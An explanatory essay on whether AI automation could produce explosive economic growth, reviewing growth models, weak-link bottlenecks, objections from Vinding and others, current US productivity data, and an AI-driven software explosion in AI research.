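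They also argue that rising wages would eventually lead to full automation, if someone can build a machine that does any job at some price. Suppose such a machine cost ten times as much as the worker it replaced. If wages rose by 2% a year and the machine never got cheaper, firms would start buying it after about 116 years. This is a good argument that automation will happen at some point, but it's weak evidence about whether it will happen this century.

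### What an AI worker would cost

The price of an AI worker matters so much because it largely determines A. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) keeps the original production function but lets firms buy workers as they buy machines. Firms do best if they spend 70% of their investment on AI workers and 30% on other capital, matching the exponents on labour and capital. Halving the price of an AI worker then raises A by 62%, because 2^0.7 is 1.62.

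The table applies their figures for the American economy, again with 25% of output invested and 5% of capital wearing out each year.

| Cost of one AI worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital (A) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.30 | 3% |
| $50,000 | 0.65 | 11% |
| $15,000 | 1.51 | 33% |
| $5,000 | 3.27 | 77% |

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the chips needed to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. They take a published estimate that the brain performs 10^15 computations a second, assume that AI software is as efficient as the brain, and use 2023 chip prices. On these assumptions, growth would be explosive straight away, without any new technology.

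This result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If the brain performs 10^16 computations a second, which is possible according to the same source, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is about what it is now. But the price of computing has been halving roughly every two and a half years. At that pace it falls tenfold in a little over eight years, so even if the higher estimate is right, explosive growth would only come later.

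Because of other simplifications, $15,000 looks too low. It covers computation but no robot body, and an industrial robot for welding costs around $100,000. A rush to buy chips would also push up their price. Chips also wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings. If 30% of all capital had to be replaced each year, the economy in the table's third row would grow at 8% instead of 33%. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that people would then have to invest about 40% of output to reach explosive growth. Some East Asian countries have invested that much.

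### Adding ideas

So far A has been a fixed number, or has risen for reasons outside the model. To explain why it rises, economists add an equation for research:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−φ)

R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

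Dividing λ by φ gives the *returns to research*, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated this at 0.32 for the American economy. Doubling cumulative research effort therefore improves technology by about 25%, and doubling technology takes nearly nine times the effort.

Growth could still accelerate despite such low returns if AI systems do the research, because extra output can then pay for more of them, just as it once supported more people. To see whether this feedback is strong enough, we can write output as Y = A × K^b, where K now includes everything that investment can increase. If people double what they put into both capital and research, K eventually doubles and A rises by a factor of 2^0.32, so output rises by a factor of 2^(b + 0.32).

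| What investment can increase | b | Output after both investments double |
|---|---|---|
| Machines, while people do the work | 0.30 | 1.5 times |
| The dividing line | 0.68 | 2 times |
| Machines and AI workers, with land slightly limiting output | 0.95 | 2.4 times |
| Machines and AI workers, with no limits | 1 | 2.5 times |

If output less than doubles, it can't fund another doubling of investment at the same pace, and growth slows unless the population rises. If it more than doubles, the next doubling comes sooner, and growth is hyperbolic. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the dividing line is where b plus the returns to research equals 1. AI workers could therefore make growth accelerate even though ideas are getting much harder to find.

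Hyperbolic growth can take a long time to become explosive. Suppose machines do all the work, A starts at a third, technology at first improves by 1% a year, research effort rises in step with output, and researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). Growth then starts at about 4% a year, passes 10% after some 32 years and reaches 30% after about 53. Output becomes infinite in the formula roughly 13 years later. An economy that starts with AI workers at $15,000 each skips the first half-century of this path.

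### Automating only production or only research

Trammell and Korinek separate the effects of automating production from those of automating research. If machines do all the production and technology improves at a steady rate, the growth rate itself grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. If machines also do the research, growth in their standard model is hyperbolic, meaning that output would become infinite in a finite time, however low the returns to research.

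Automating research alone would do much less in the long run. Making things would still require people, so b would stay low, and the feedback would be too weak to sustain itself under Bloom and colleagues' estimate. Long-run growth in technology would rise only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

There could still be a large temporary surge in growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, which is about the number of human researchers in the world. The number of virtual researchers the chips could run had been doubling every ten months. Returns to research are also much higher in a few fields, including AI software, than in the economy as a whole. If the surge helped researchers automate production, the faster growth would be permanent.

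The research equation may be wrong. In some growth theories, technology can improve only so fast, perhaps because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. In others, faster invention gives firms less reason to invent, because each invention makes money only until somebody comes up with a better one. Either limit could explain why growth has stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers rose enormously. Neither would stop growth from accelerating once machines did all the production, because technology (A) would still be improving.

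### A simulation that starts from today

These equations describe an economy after automation. Epoch AI's larger model, described in *GATE* (2025), also covers the transition. Investment buys computing power. Some of this trains AI systems to do more kinds of task, and the rest runs them as digital workers, whose output pays for more investment. Research improves chips and AI software, but technology in the rest of the economy stays fixed. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest so that people can consume as much as possible over time.

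Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE* (2025), puts modelled growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the model's standard settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI can do 50% to 70%.

Potlogea and Ho then tried less favourable assumptions, in which AI developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, investors didn't know how far automation would go, and workers who lost their jobs to AI never moved to other tasks. Under these assumptions, growth was 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive only around full automation.

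The standard settings also put world growth at 23% in 2027, which startled the hosts of the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Potlogea and Ho themselves call this far too aggressive to be plausible. The figure is so high partly because the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. For comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, then one of the largest plans for AI data centres, was to cost $500 billion.

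Potlogea and Ho take this gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as good a reason to doubt the model, which assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task and that digital workers need no robots. Epoch AI recommends using the results to understand how the process works, not as precise forecasts. The results are most useful for showing that growth could speed up greatly before automation is complete.

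### How likely the researchers think it is

Davidson estimates a more than 30% chance that people will develop sufficiently advanced AI in time for explosive growth this century. If they do, he thinks the chance of explosive growth is more than one in three. Multiplying these gives his headline figure, a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century. Elsewhere in the report he estimates this chance at about 30%, which is consistent with the headline figure because 10% is only a minimum.

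Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" (a probability between 33% and 66%) if AI can do nearly all work, and they think anything below 20% is unreasonably low. They base this on an assessment of nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and a preference for human services. They rate five as unlikely to prevent explosive growth (10% to 33% each) and four as very unlikely (1% to 10% each).

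Nine objections that are each weak can together make explosive growth unlikely. If five of them each had a 20% chance of preventing it, the other four each had a 5% chance, and all were independent, the chance that none would prevent it would be only 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at a higher figure because they think the objections tend to be right or wrong together. For instance, if large numbers of AI systems turn out to be very good at solving problems, they should help to overcome several obstacles at once. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong the connection is, and the probability of explosive growth depends heavily on it.

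Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities. Potlogea and Ho argue only against extreme confidence, such as putting the chance this century below 1% or above 99%.

Many models point to faster growth, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they all assume that money can buy workers. Economic data don't yet show this happening. The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests of whether the American economy was moving towards a growth explosion, using data up to about 2014. Five showed no movement towards one, and the other two suggested a date around 2100. Trammell and Korinek report that extending the analysis to 2025 doesn't change the conclusion. They add that if AI automated research first, there might be very little warning in these data.

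### Models that need an exact number

Economists have long complained that many growth models work only if some quantity has one exact value. In 1962 Marvin Frankel derived Y = AK for an economy of human workers by assuming that twice as much capital per worker makes each worker exactly twice as productive. If the true effect were slightly smaller, growth would die away, and if it were slightly larger, output would become infinite. The Nobel-winning growth economist Robert Solow said one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck.

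The assumption that output is proportional to capital (Y = AK) is easier to justify when machines do all the work, since copying a factory and its AI staff should double output. Land and minerals can't be copied, though, so the true exponent on capital is probably a little below 1. Growth would then eventually fade without new ideas. With new ideas and returns to research of 0.32, growth accelerates for any exponent above 0.68, so the case for acceleration doesn't depend on the exponent being exactly 1.

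Davidson questions the usual forecast of steady growth. New technology makes research easier by giving researchers better tools, but harder by using up the easy discoveries. Growth stays constant only if these effects cancel out exactly, and he sees no reason why they should. The explanation he finds most convincing, with a probability of about 75%, is that growth was steady only because the number of researchers grew exponentially. This explanation suggests that growth will stagnate without AI researchers.

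One model produces steady growth without requiring a parameter to have an exact value. In a 2020 paper, Pietro Peretto argued that when research becomes more rewarding, people start new firms, which spreads research money more thinly and holds growth down. Davidson doubts this, partly because it implies that a ban on new firms would make output infinite. He still gives about a 20% chance that some mechanism will keep growth steady until 2100.

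### Models that go to infinity

Solow also mocked models in which output becomes infinite by a fixed date. He wrote that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any limit eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". Davidson replies that a theory can be accurate within one range and fail outside it, as Newton's laws of motion do near the speed of light, so growth might pass 30% long before the models fail.

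How far output could grow depends partly on physical resources. Erdil and Besiroglu note that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that people use far less energy than the Earth receives from the Sun. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold even if people never used land or energy more efficiently. At 30% a year, a hundredfold increase would take nearly 18 years.

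The speed of the transition therefore matters. With AI workers at $15,000 each, growth would be explosive from the start and could remain so for more than a decade before output reached a hundredfold limit. In the slower example, growth took 53 years to reach 30%, and output would have risen about 300-fold by then. If output could only rise a hundredfold, that economy would never grow explosively, even though its equation is hyperbolic.

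A fixed supply of land can also slow growth without stopping it. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5%. At 5%, full automation would eventually raise growth to 20 times the rate at which technology improves. The technological progress that now produces about 2% growth in income per person would then produce about 27%. But with A starting at a third, the economy would take about two centuries to get within 10% of that rate, so long-run figures like this are a poor guide to the coming decades.

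A model can produce fast growth without output going to infinity. Epoch AI kept general technology fixed in its model, partly because infinite future consumption would make the planner's problem very hard to solve, and its simulations still produced growth above 30%.

### Compared with earlier accelerations

The table compares the models' growth rates with those of the past.

| Economy | Growth per year | Time to double |
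|---|---|---|
| World, around 5000 BC | 0.03% | 2,300 years |
| World, around 1400 | 0.3% | 230 years |
| World, early twentieth century | 3% | 23 years |
| China, average for 1979 to 2018 | 9.5% | 8 years |
| Epoch AI's less favourable case, with AI able to do 40% of tasks | 12% | 6 years |
| Threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| AI workers at $15,000 each | 33% | 2.4 years |

A rise from 3% to 30% would be tenfold, like each of the two increases before it. It would be much smaller than the speed-ups of more than a hundredfold that Hanson finds for farming and industry. Davidson points out that someone in 1400 who relied only on past growth rates would have ruled out 3%.

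Another tenfold increase would be more unusual for its speed than its size. The last one took about 500 years, and this one would have to happen within 75 years to arrive by 2100. China has shown that a large economy can expand its factories and cities at nearly 10% a year for decades, but it did so largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

Davidson also adjusted Roodman's model to start from the actual growth rate. This delayed the median date for explosive growth by about 40 years, to 2082, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870. Such a wide range gives little guidance on timing, which depends much more on when AI can do most jobs and how much it costs to run.

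## What could hold growth down

Growth could accelerate if machines could do every job, but it might not if they could do only most of them. The remaining jobs could become a *bottleneck*, a task or input that improves slowly and limits the whole economy however fast the rest improves. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) built this idea into a growth model of AI. They suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what it needs and can't easily improve.

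The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy. Farming is the standard example. Machinery and fertiliser made food cheap, so people in rich countries now spend most of their money on other things. Many of these, such as nursing and teaching, have improved slowly. Because farming is now a small share of these economies, doubling its productivity again would raise total output only a little.

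### Perfect machines for half the tasks

Suppose output depends on many equally important tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, so plenty of one task is a poor replacement for another. Output is then

Y = 1 / (average of 1/y over all tasks)

where y is the amount of each task that the economy completes. If y is 1 for every task, Y is also 1. Now let productivity become infinite in half the tasks. For these tasks 1/y is zero, so the average falls to 0.5 and output only doubles. If productivity becomes infinite in 90% of the tasks, the average falls to 0.1 and output rises tenfold. Travel follows the same rule. Someone who could teleport across half of every journey would still have to walk the other half, so their average speed would only double.

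Charles Jones, who worked on the 2017 model, has since developed it with Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula. If a share s of all spending now goes to the tasks that become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The table shows how much depends on σ.

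| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of spending | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive labour | 33% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of all tasks | 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Nine tasks in ten | 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, so in their model even perfect machines for all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that a later article by Jones reaches almost the same figure, 19%, although it counts cognitive labour as half of all inputs. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2.

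These figures assume that nobody changes jobs. If machines took over half the tasks and the displaced workers moved to the other half, each remaining task would have twice as many workers. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would then rise fourfold instead of twofold. With 90% of tasks automated, it would rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The bottleneck is therefore much less severe if people can retrain, though retraining a programmer as a nurse could take years.

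### Evidence for weak links

Economists also call bottleneck tasks weak links. Michael Kremer, whose model of population and ideas appeared earlier, developed a version of this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-rings on the space shuttle *Challenger*. These rubber seals failed in cold weather in 1986 and destroyed the shuttle, however well its other parts worked.

Computers are the main evidence that weak links matter for the whole economy. Jones notes that a computer on a desk today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person still grows at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that information technology earns only a few per cent of the value the economy produces. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money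 on them as they became cheaper.

Jones also mentions another possible explanation for steady growth. Without great inventions such as electricity, engines and computers, growth might have fallen below 2%. If so, AI could be the next invention that keeps growth going without speeding it up.

Both explanations depend on machines being limited to particular tasks. A computer from the 1990s couldn't learn a new job when the price of its old one fell, so people had to do everything it couldn't. The low elasticity is good evidence about the effects of partial automation, but it can't be used to predict how many tasks people will still be doing in 2040.

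### How long the last tasks take

To forecast this, Jones and Tonetti looked at how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. No official statistics record it, so they asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". From it, they estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in American business as a whole in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

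Machines have improved at the tasks they already do at least three percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. But most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, but machines had still improved, the economy would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital can't explain.

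By these estimates, machines take over about 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year. At this rate, people's share of tasks halves every 41 years, so it would fall from 19% in 2023 to 10% in about 2061. At 4% a year, the rate Jones and Tonetti use for the computer industry, it would reach 10% by 2039.

They simulated both rates, and Jones gave updated results in May 2026. If past patterns continue, annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.3% by 2040, and incomes in 2060 are 15% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. In the March version of the fast simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people have to keep doing some essential tasks.

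The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7% a year, which is too high for its first few years because the American economy hasn't kept up that rate since then. But the slow simulation is closer to an explosion than it appears. Jones and Tonetti give a rough condition for the case in which people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth explodes if 0.5% plus 1.43 times the yearly automation rate is more than 3%. That requires an automation rate above about 1.75%, and they estimate that the past rate was 1.7%. Given a small error in ChatGPT's estimates, the true rate could be high enough for an explosion, although growth would still accelerate slowly at first.

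### Which tasks people might keep

Weak links no longer limit growth if machines can do every task. Growth then depends on how fast machines improve and multiply, as in the models of full automation. Jones and Tonetti agree, and growth explodes in their simulations when people have no tasks left.

They think people will keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as looking after a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because general-purpose robots seem likely to arrive around the end of this decade. On this view,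 robots already learn well enough, and the remaining problems are fairly ordinary hardware engineering.

Bayesian Investor relies mainly on METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer software tasks, and on the large assumption that physical work will follow the same pattern. A program can try a coding problem a thousand times and check each attempt, but a robot electrician that tests its work by trial and error might start a fire. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning. They completed an American desert race in 2005, but more than 20 years later they still do only a small share of the world's driving.

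Some of these examples matter more than others. An economy could grow extremely fast without robot footballers, because people would still watch human ones. Wiring could hold growth down, because every new factory and data centre needs it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links, and the disagreement is largely about tasks like wiring.

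Even with a permanent weak link, growth might be explosive for a while. Suppose people must always do 5% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Perfect machines for the other 95% would raise output twentyfold before growth slowed to the rate at which people improve. An economy growing at 30% a year would take more than 11 years to grow that much.

A preference for human service could be another weak link. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the American think tank FAI, points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet a barista in Washington earned $17.47 an hour plus tips, while wages in India averaged $2 to $3 an hour. People in rich cities can afford to pay for human service. If they spent most of their extra income on it, output would grow slowly however good machines became. But a rich person can buy only so many hours of service in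 a day, and the owners of AI firms could spend their profits on more factories and computers, which also count as output.

### Vinding's two models

Vinding thinks the debate starts from two pictures of what drives technology. In one, which he associates with Good and Yudkowsky, human cognition is the main bottleneck. On this view, once AI can do nearly everything the human mind can, progress depends on AI systems that keep improving themselves, and the economy may double in months or weeks.

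In the other picture, human minds are one important tool among many, alongside mines, microscopes and power stations. People in 1950 couldn't have built today's chip factories even if they had known the design, because they would first have had to build the tools to make the tools. On this view, AI that thinks better than people removes only one limit, so growth continues roughly as before. Vinding finds this picture more plausible and counts Naam among its supporters. Hanson fits neither group neatly, since he expects explosive growth but thinks a whole economy of machines will produce it.

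Vinding's best evidence is that computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950, and later overtook them at many other tasks, without a growth explosion. If human cognition were the main bottleneck, he argues, growth should be rising as machines take over more cognitive work. Instead, world economic growth fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

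However, the weak-link model predicts the same history even if human cognition is the main bottleneck. Perfect arithmetic adds little while people still have to choose what to calculate. Suppose thinking consists of ten equally important skills and machines have mastered three. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output has risen by 43%, and mastering six more would multiply it by another seven. Computers' past effects are therefore weak evidence for either of Vinding's two models over the other.

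Growth has also slowed for a reason unrelated to machines. World population growth has halved since 1968, which explains nearly half of the fall in output growth. Growth in output per person has slowed in rich countries too, so Vinding still has a point, but AI could make up for a shortage of new workers.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

Research has become less productive, which Vinding also takes as a reason to expect slow growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, measures research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. In the American economy, this ratio has halved about every 13 years, so the country has had to double its research effort that often to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. In the paper's most famous example, keeping up the usual doubling of the number of components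 on a computer chip came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The number of human researchers can't keep growing forever as fast as Bloom and colleagues' figure requires. The number of AI researchers might. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the number of virtual researchers Nvidia's chips could run had been doubling every ten months, about 16 times as fast as required. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas is therefore a strong reason to expect slower growth without AI researchers, but a much weaker one if AI can do a researcher's whole job.

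Erdil and Besiroglu use Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for the returns to research, which is based on a gradual increase in human researchers. FAI doubts that the returns would stay at that level if the number of researchers suddenly rose sharply. Without a major technological breakthrough, it expects them to fall towards zero, much as each extra worker adds little when a country has an almost unlimited supply of migrant labour. Nobody has data on a million extra researchers arriving in a year, so neither a constant 0.32 nor a fall towards zero has direct support.

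FAI also cites research by the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that productivity tends to rise by equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows at 2% at first but at only 1% after 50 years. On this view, AI might make the yearly gains much larger, in which case growth would jump and then gradually fall. American data show only one such jump in 130 years, around 1930, after factories had widely adopted electricity. FAI therefore concludes that AI is likely to speed growth up for a time, perhaps dramatically, but that sustained growth of 30% a year is hard to imagine.

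### Chips and computing power

In 2021 Vinding argued that computer hardware was improving more slowly than before. Chip makers had kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip by shrinking them, but a transistor can't be smaller than an atom. By then, the 500 fastest supercomputers together were slower than the single fastest one would have been if the trend from 1993 to 2013 had continued.

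*Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* also addresses an obvious counterexample, the explosive growth between 2012 and 2018 in the computing power used for the largest AI training runs. Vinding wrote that this growth "does not appear to have continued after 2018". He thought much of it had been unsustainable, since the AI company DeepMind lost more than a billion dollars from 2016 to 2018.

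This was reasonable when he wrote it but soon proved wrong. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ calculations, roughly as many as DeepMind had used for its Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 70 times as many calculations as GPT-3, and xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. The computing power used for training kept growing, by a little more than fourfold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, though more slowly than the roughly elevenfold a year before 2018.

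Spending also grew far beyond what Vinding thought sustainable. American investment in data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, which is more in half a day than DeepMind lost over those three years. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* cites a projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of American output a year.

Vinding's underlying concern still applies on a longer timescale. Developers kept up the growth in computing power partly by buying many more chips, and the cost of doing so can't grow faster than the economy forever. Spending is now 2.5% of American output, and if it doubled every year, it would exceed the country's entire output in a little over five years. After that, faster growth in computing power would require either much better chips or a much faster-growing economy.

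### How far machines are from physical limits

Vinding also points out that many machines can barely become more efficient. Electric motors and pumps already turn about 90% of the energy they use into useful work, so even perfect ones would do only 11% more with the same energy. He expects growth to depend increasingly on building more machines, and he doubts that better software would help much with this. World output and energy use have grown together, so explosive growth in output would probably need explosive growth in energy production.

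But motors are unusually close to their limit. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, an ideal heat pump could deliver about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity, while real ones deliver about four. Crops on a typical field turn only about 0.1% of the sunlight into food. The machines that crush ore for mines are about 1% efficient. Ordinary computing could use about 100,000 times less energy before reaching its physical limit.

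High efficiency also limits only further gains in efficiency, not other kinds of progress. An electric motor in 2026 may waste almost as much energy as one from 1970, but it can drive a surgical robot instead of a fan. Vinding's evidence suggests that growth will have to come from new uses and more machines, which would need more land, metal and power. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of the main weak links after 2030, once human labour no longer is.

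Vinding cites estimates that information processing would reach its ultimate physical limits in less than 250 years if it kept growing at current rates, so growth must slow at some point. It could still speed up greatly first, but it would then reach those limits sooner.

### Slow institutions and slow experiments

A technology can also be ready long before people use it widely. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also consider both transformative and "normal". Jones notes that electricity and computers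 each took about 50 years to change the economy.

In medicine, for example, AI might find promising drugs much faster, but the drugs would still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. Suppose a new drug needs four years of laboratory work and eight years of trials. If AI reduced the laboratory work to an afternoon, the drug would arrive after eight years instead of twelve.

AI could help more than this suggests, because it could increase the number of useful drugs without making any trial shorter. Most drugs that enter trials fail, and AI could choose better candidates. If AI also made trials cheaper, hospitals could run more of them at once. The first results would still take eight years, but many more could arrive after that.

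Some delays are physical, since a doctor can't know whether a treatment prevents strokes over ten years until ten years have passed. Others come from rules that people could change. Kapoor and colleagues criticise those who only point out that trials are slow. They want researchers to ask what prevents testing by computer simulation and how regulators could work differently. They also criticise people who expect a superintelligent AI to remove every obstacle.

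Regulation would have to be nearly universal to hold down world growth for long. Suppose countries with 5% of world output allowed AI to do almost everything and grew at 30% a year, while the rest grew at 3%. The faster group would produce half of world output within 13 years. It might not manage this alone, since it would need materials and customers from the slower countries, but those countries would be under heavy pressure to follow.

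Yudkowsky agrees that institutions slow technology down, but he thinks growth could stay ordinary until AI became powerful enough to act without their permission. Slow adoption is therefore a much stronger argument against an economic explosion than against a leap in ability.

### Effects on the American economy so far

The clearest effect of AI on output comes from building data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to the White House, estimated in November that this had raised American output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying boom in share prices. He used a public Federal Reserve model. Spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of output, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment.

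Imports don't add to American output, but they count in gross world product, because a chip made in Taiwan is part of Taiwan's output. The effect on countries that make the equipment could therefore be much larger than 0.3%. Furman also warns in *What If?* that the model tends to show small responses, partly because economists fitted it to data from calmer times.

More importantly, the estimate measures spending on AI and leaves out the work AI does. Building a thousand empty offices would also raise output for a while. To see whether AI is making the economy more productive, economists look at output per hour, which Furman says has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. He said in an interview that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total over that period (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*).

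CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment, grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI use was growing rapidly but that most firms used it little or not at all. It attributes the recent rise in productivity mainly to causes that predate generative AI. Most of the analysis dates from June 2026, so it can't cover models released since then.

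Furman divides firms into three groups. Most don't yet use AI on a large scale. Some have hired people to work out how to use it and are less productive for now, because the extra hours haven't raised output. Perhaps one firm in ten has learned to use it well and gained a lot. If he is right, productivity could rise considerably even if AI itself stopped improving.

### What economists expect

Most of the recent forecasts by economists are far below explosive growth. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. The table compares these two estimates, both cited by Jones and Tonetti, with later forecasts, which measure slightly different things.

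| Forecast | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Extra yearly productivity growth over ten years | under 0.1 points |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Extra yearly productivity growth over ten years | 0.7 points |
| Furman, July 2026 | Yearly growth in output per hour | about 2.5%, up from 1.5% |
| Jones, if past patterns continue | Growth in income per person in 2040 | 2.3% |
| Jones, if all machines improve like computers | Growth in income per person in 2040 | 13% |
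| Bayesian Investor | Economic growth by 2040 | at least 30% |

Furman rejects the 10% annual growth that he says some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Jones offers his two results as extremes and expects something in between. The two results are far apart because they assume machines take over tasks at different speeds, so the gap would remain even if every economist accepted the weak-link model.

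Current data count against the most aggressive forecasts. Epoch AI's standard simulation produced world growth of 23% in 2027, which would require an almost immediate break from anything in current productivity figures. We can infer much less from them about the 2030s and 2040s, because weak links make the effects of automation small at first and large late in the process.

Suppose machines perfect another tenth of all tasks each year, with an elasticity of 0.5 and nobody changing jobs. Output rises by 11% in the first year and 20% in the fifth, and it doubles in the ninth, when machines go from 80% to 90% of tasks. Real automation started long ago and has been much slower, but it follows the same pattern. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never automates the last 3% of tasks.

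The share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year would be a better early sign of a growth explosion than output. If that share rose from 1.7% to 4% and stayed there, Jones and Tonetti's model would predict an explosion even while output was still growing at an ordinary rate. Their measurements end in 2023, before most firms began using generative AI.

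## AI systems that speed up AI research

AI may take over most of the work of AI research before it does so in other fields. The work is almost entirely digital, many of its results are easy to measure, and AI companies have detailed records of how their staff do it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development (R&D) work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

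AI systems that do AI research can produce better AI systems, which can then do more research. A better chip design helps only after a factory has made the chips, which can take years, but a better training method or faster code can go into use almost at once. Most analysts therefore focus on a software explosion, in which AI progress speeds up even though the stock of chips stays the same.

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level and cost about as much to run as they do now, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least a few million top researchers. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. AI systems haven't reached expert level. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

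### When the loop sustains itself

Yudkowsky compared this kind of loop to the neutron chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. Suppose each improvement to an AI system lets it find k more. If k is 0.5, one improvement by a human researcher becomes two in total, counting the original (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If k is 0.9, it becomes ten. In both cases progress is faster but still depends on people supplying new ideas. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

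The comparison leaves out that improvements get harder to find. We can account for this by making performance proportional to E^r, where E is all the research effort so far and r is the returns to research. Performance here means the amount of research that AI systems can do in a year on a fixed stock of chips. If AI systems do all the research, we can then work out how long each doubling of performance takes.

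1. Performance doubles when E has grown by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
3. The AI systems are now twice as productive, so they supply that effort twice as fast.
4. The doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

The table starts each case with a doubling that takes 12 months.

| Doubling of performance | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
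|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fifth | 16 years | 12 months | 3 months |
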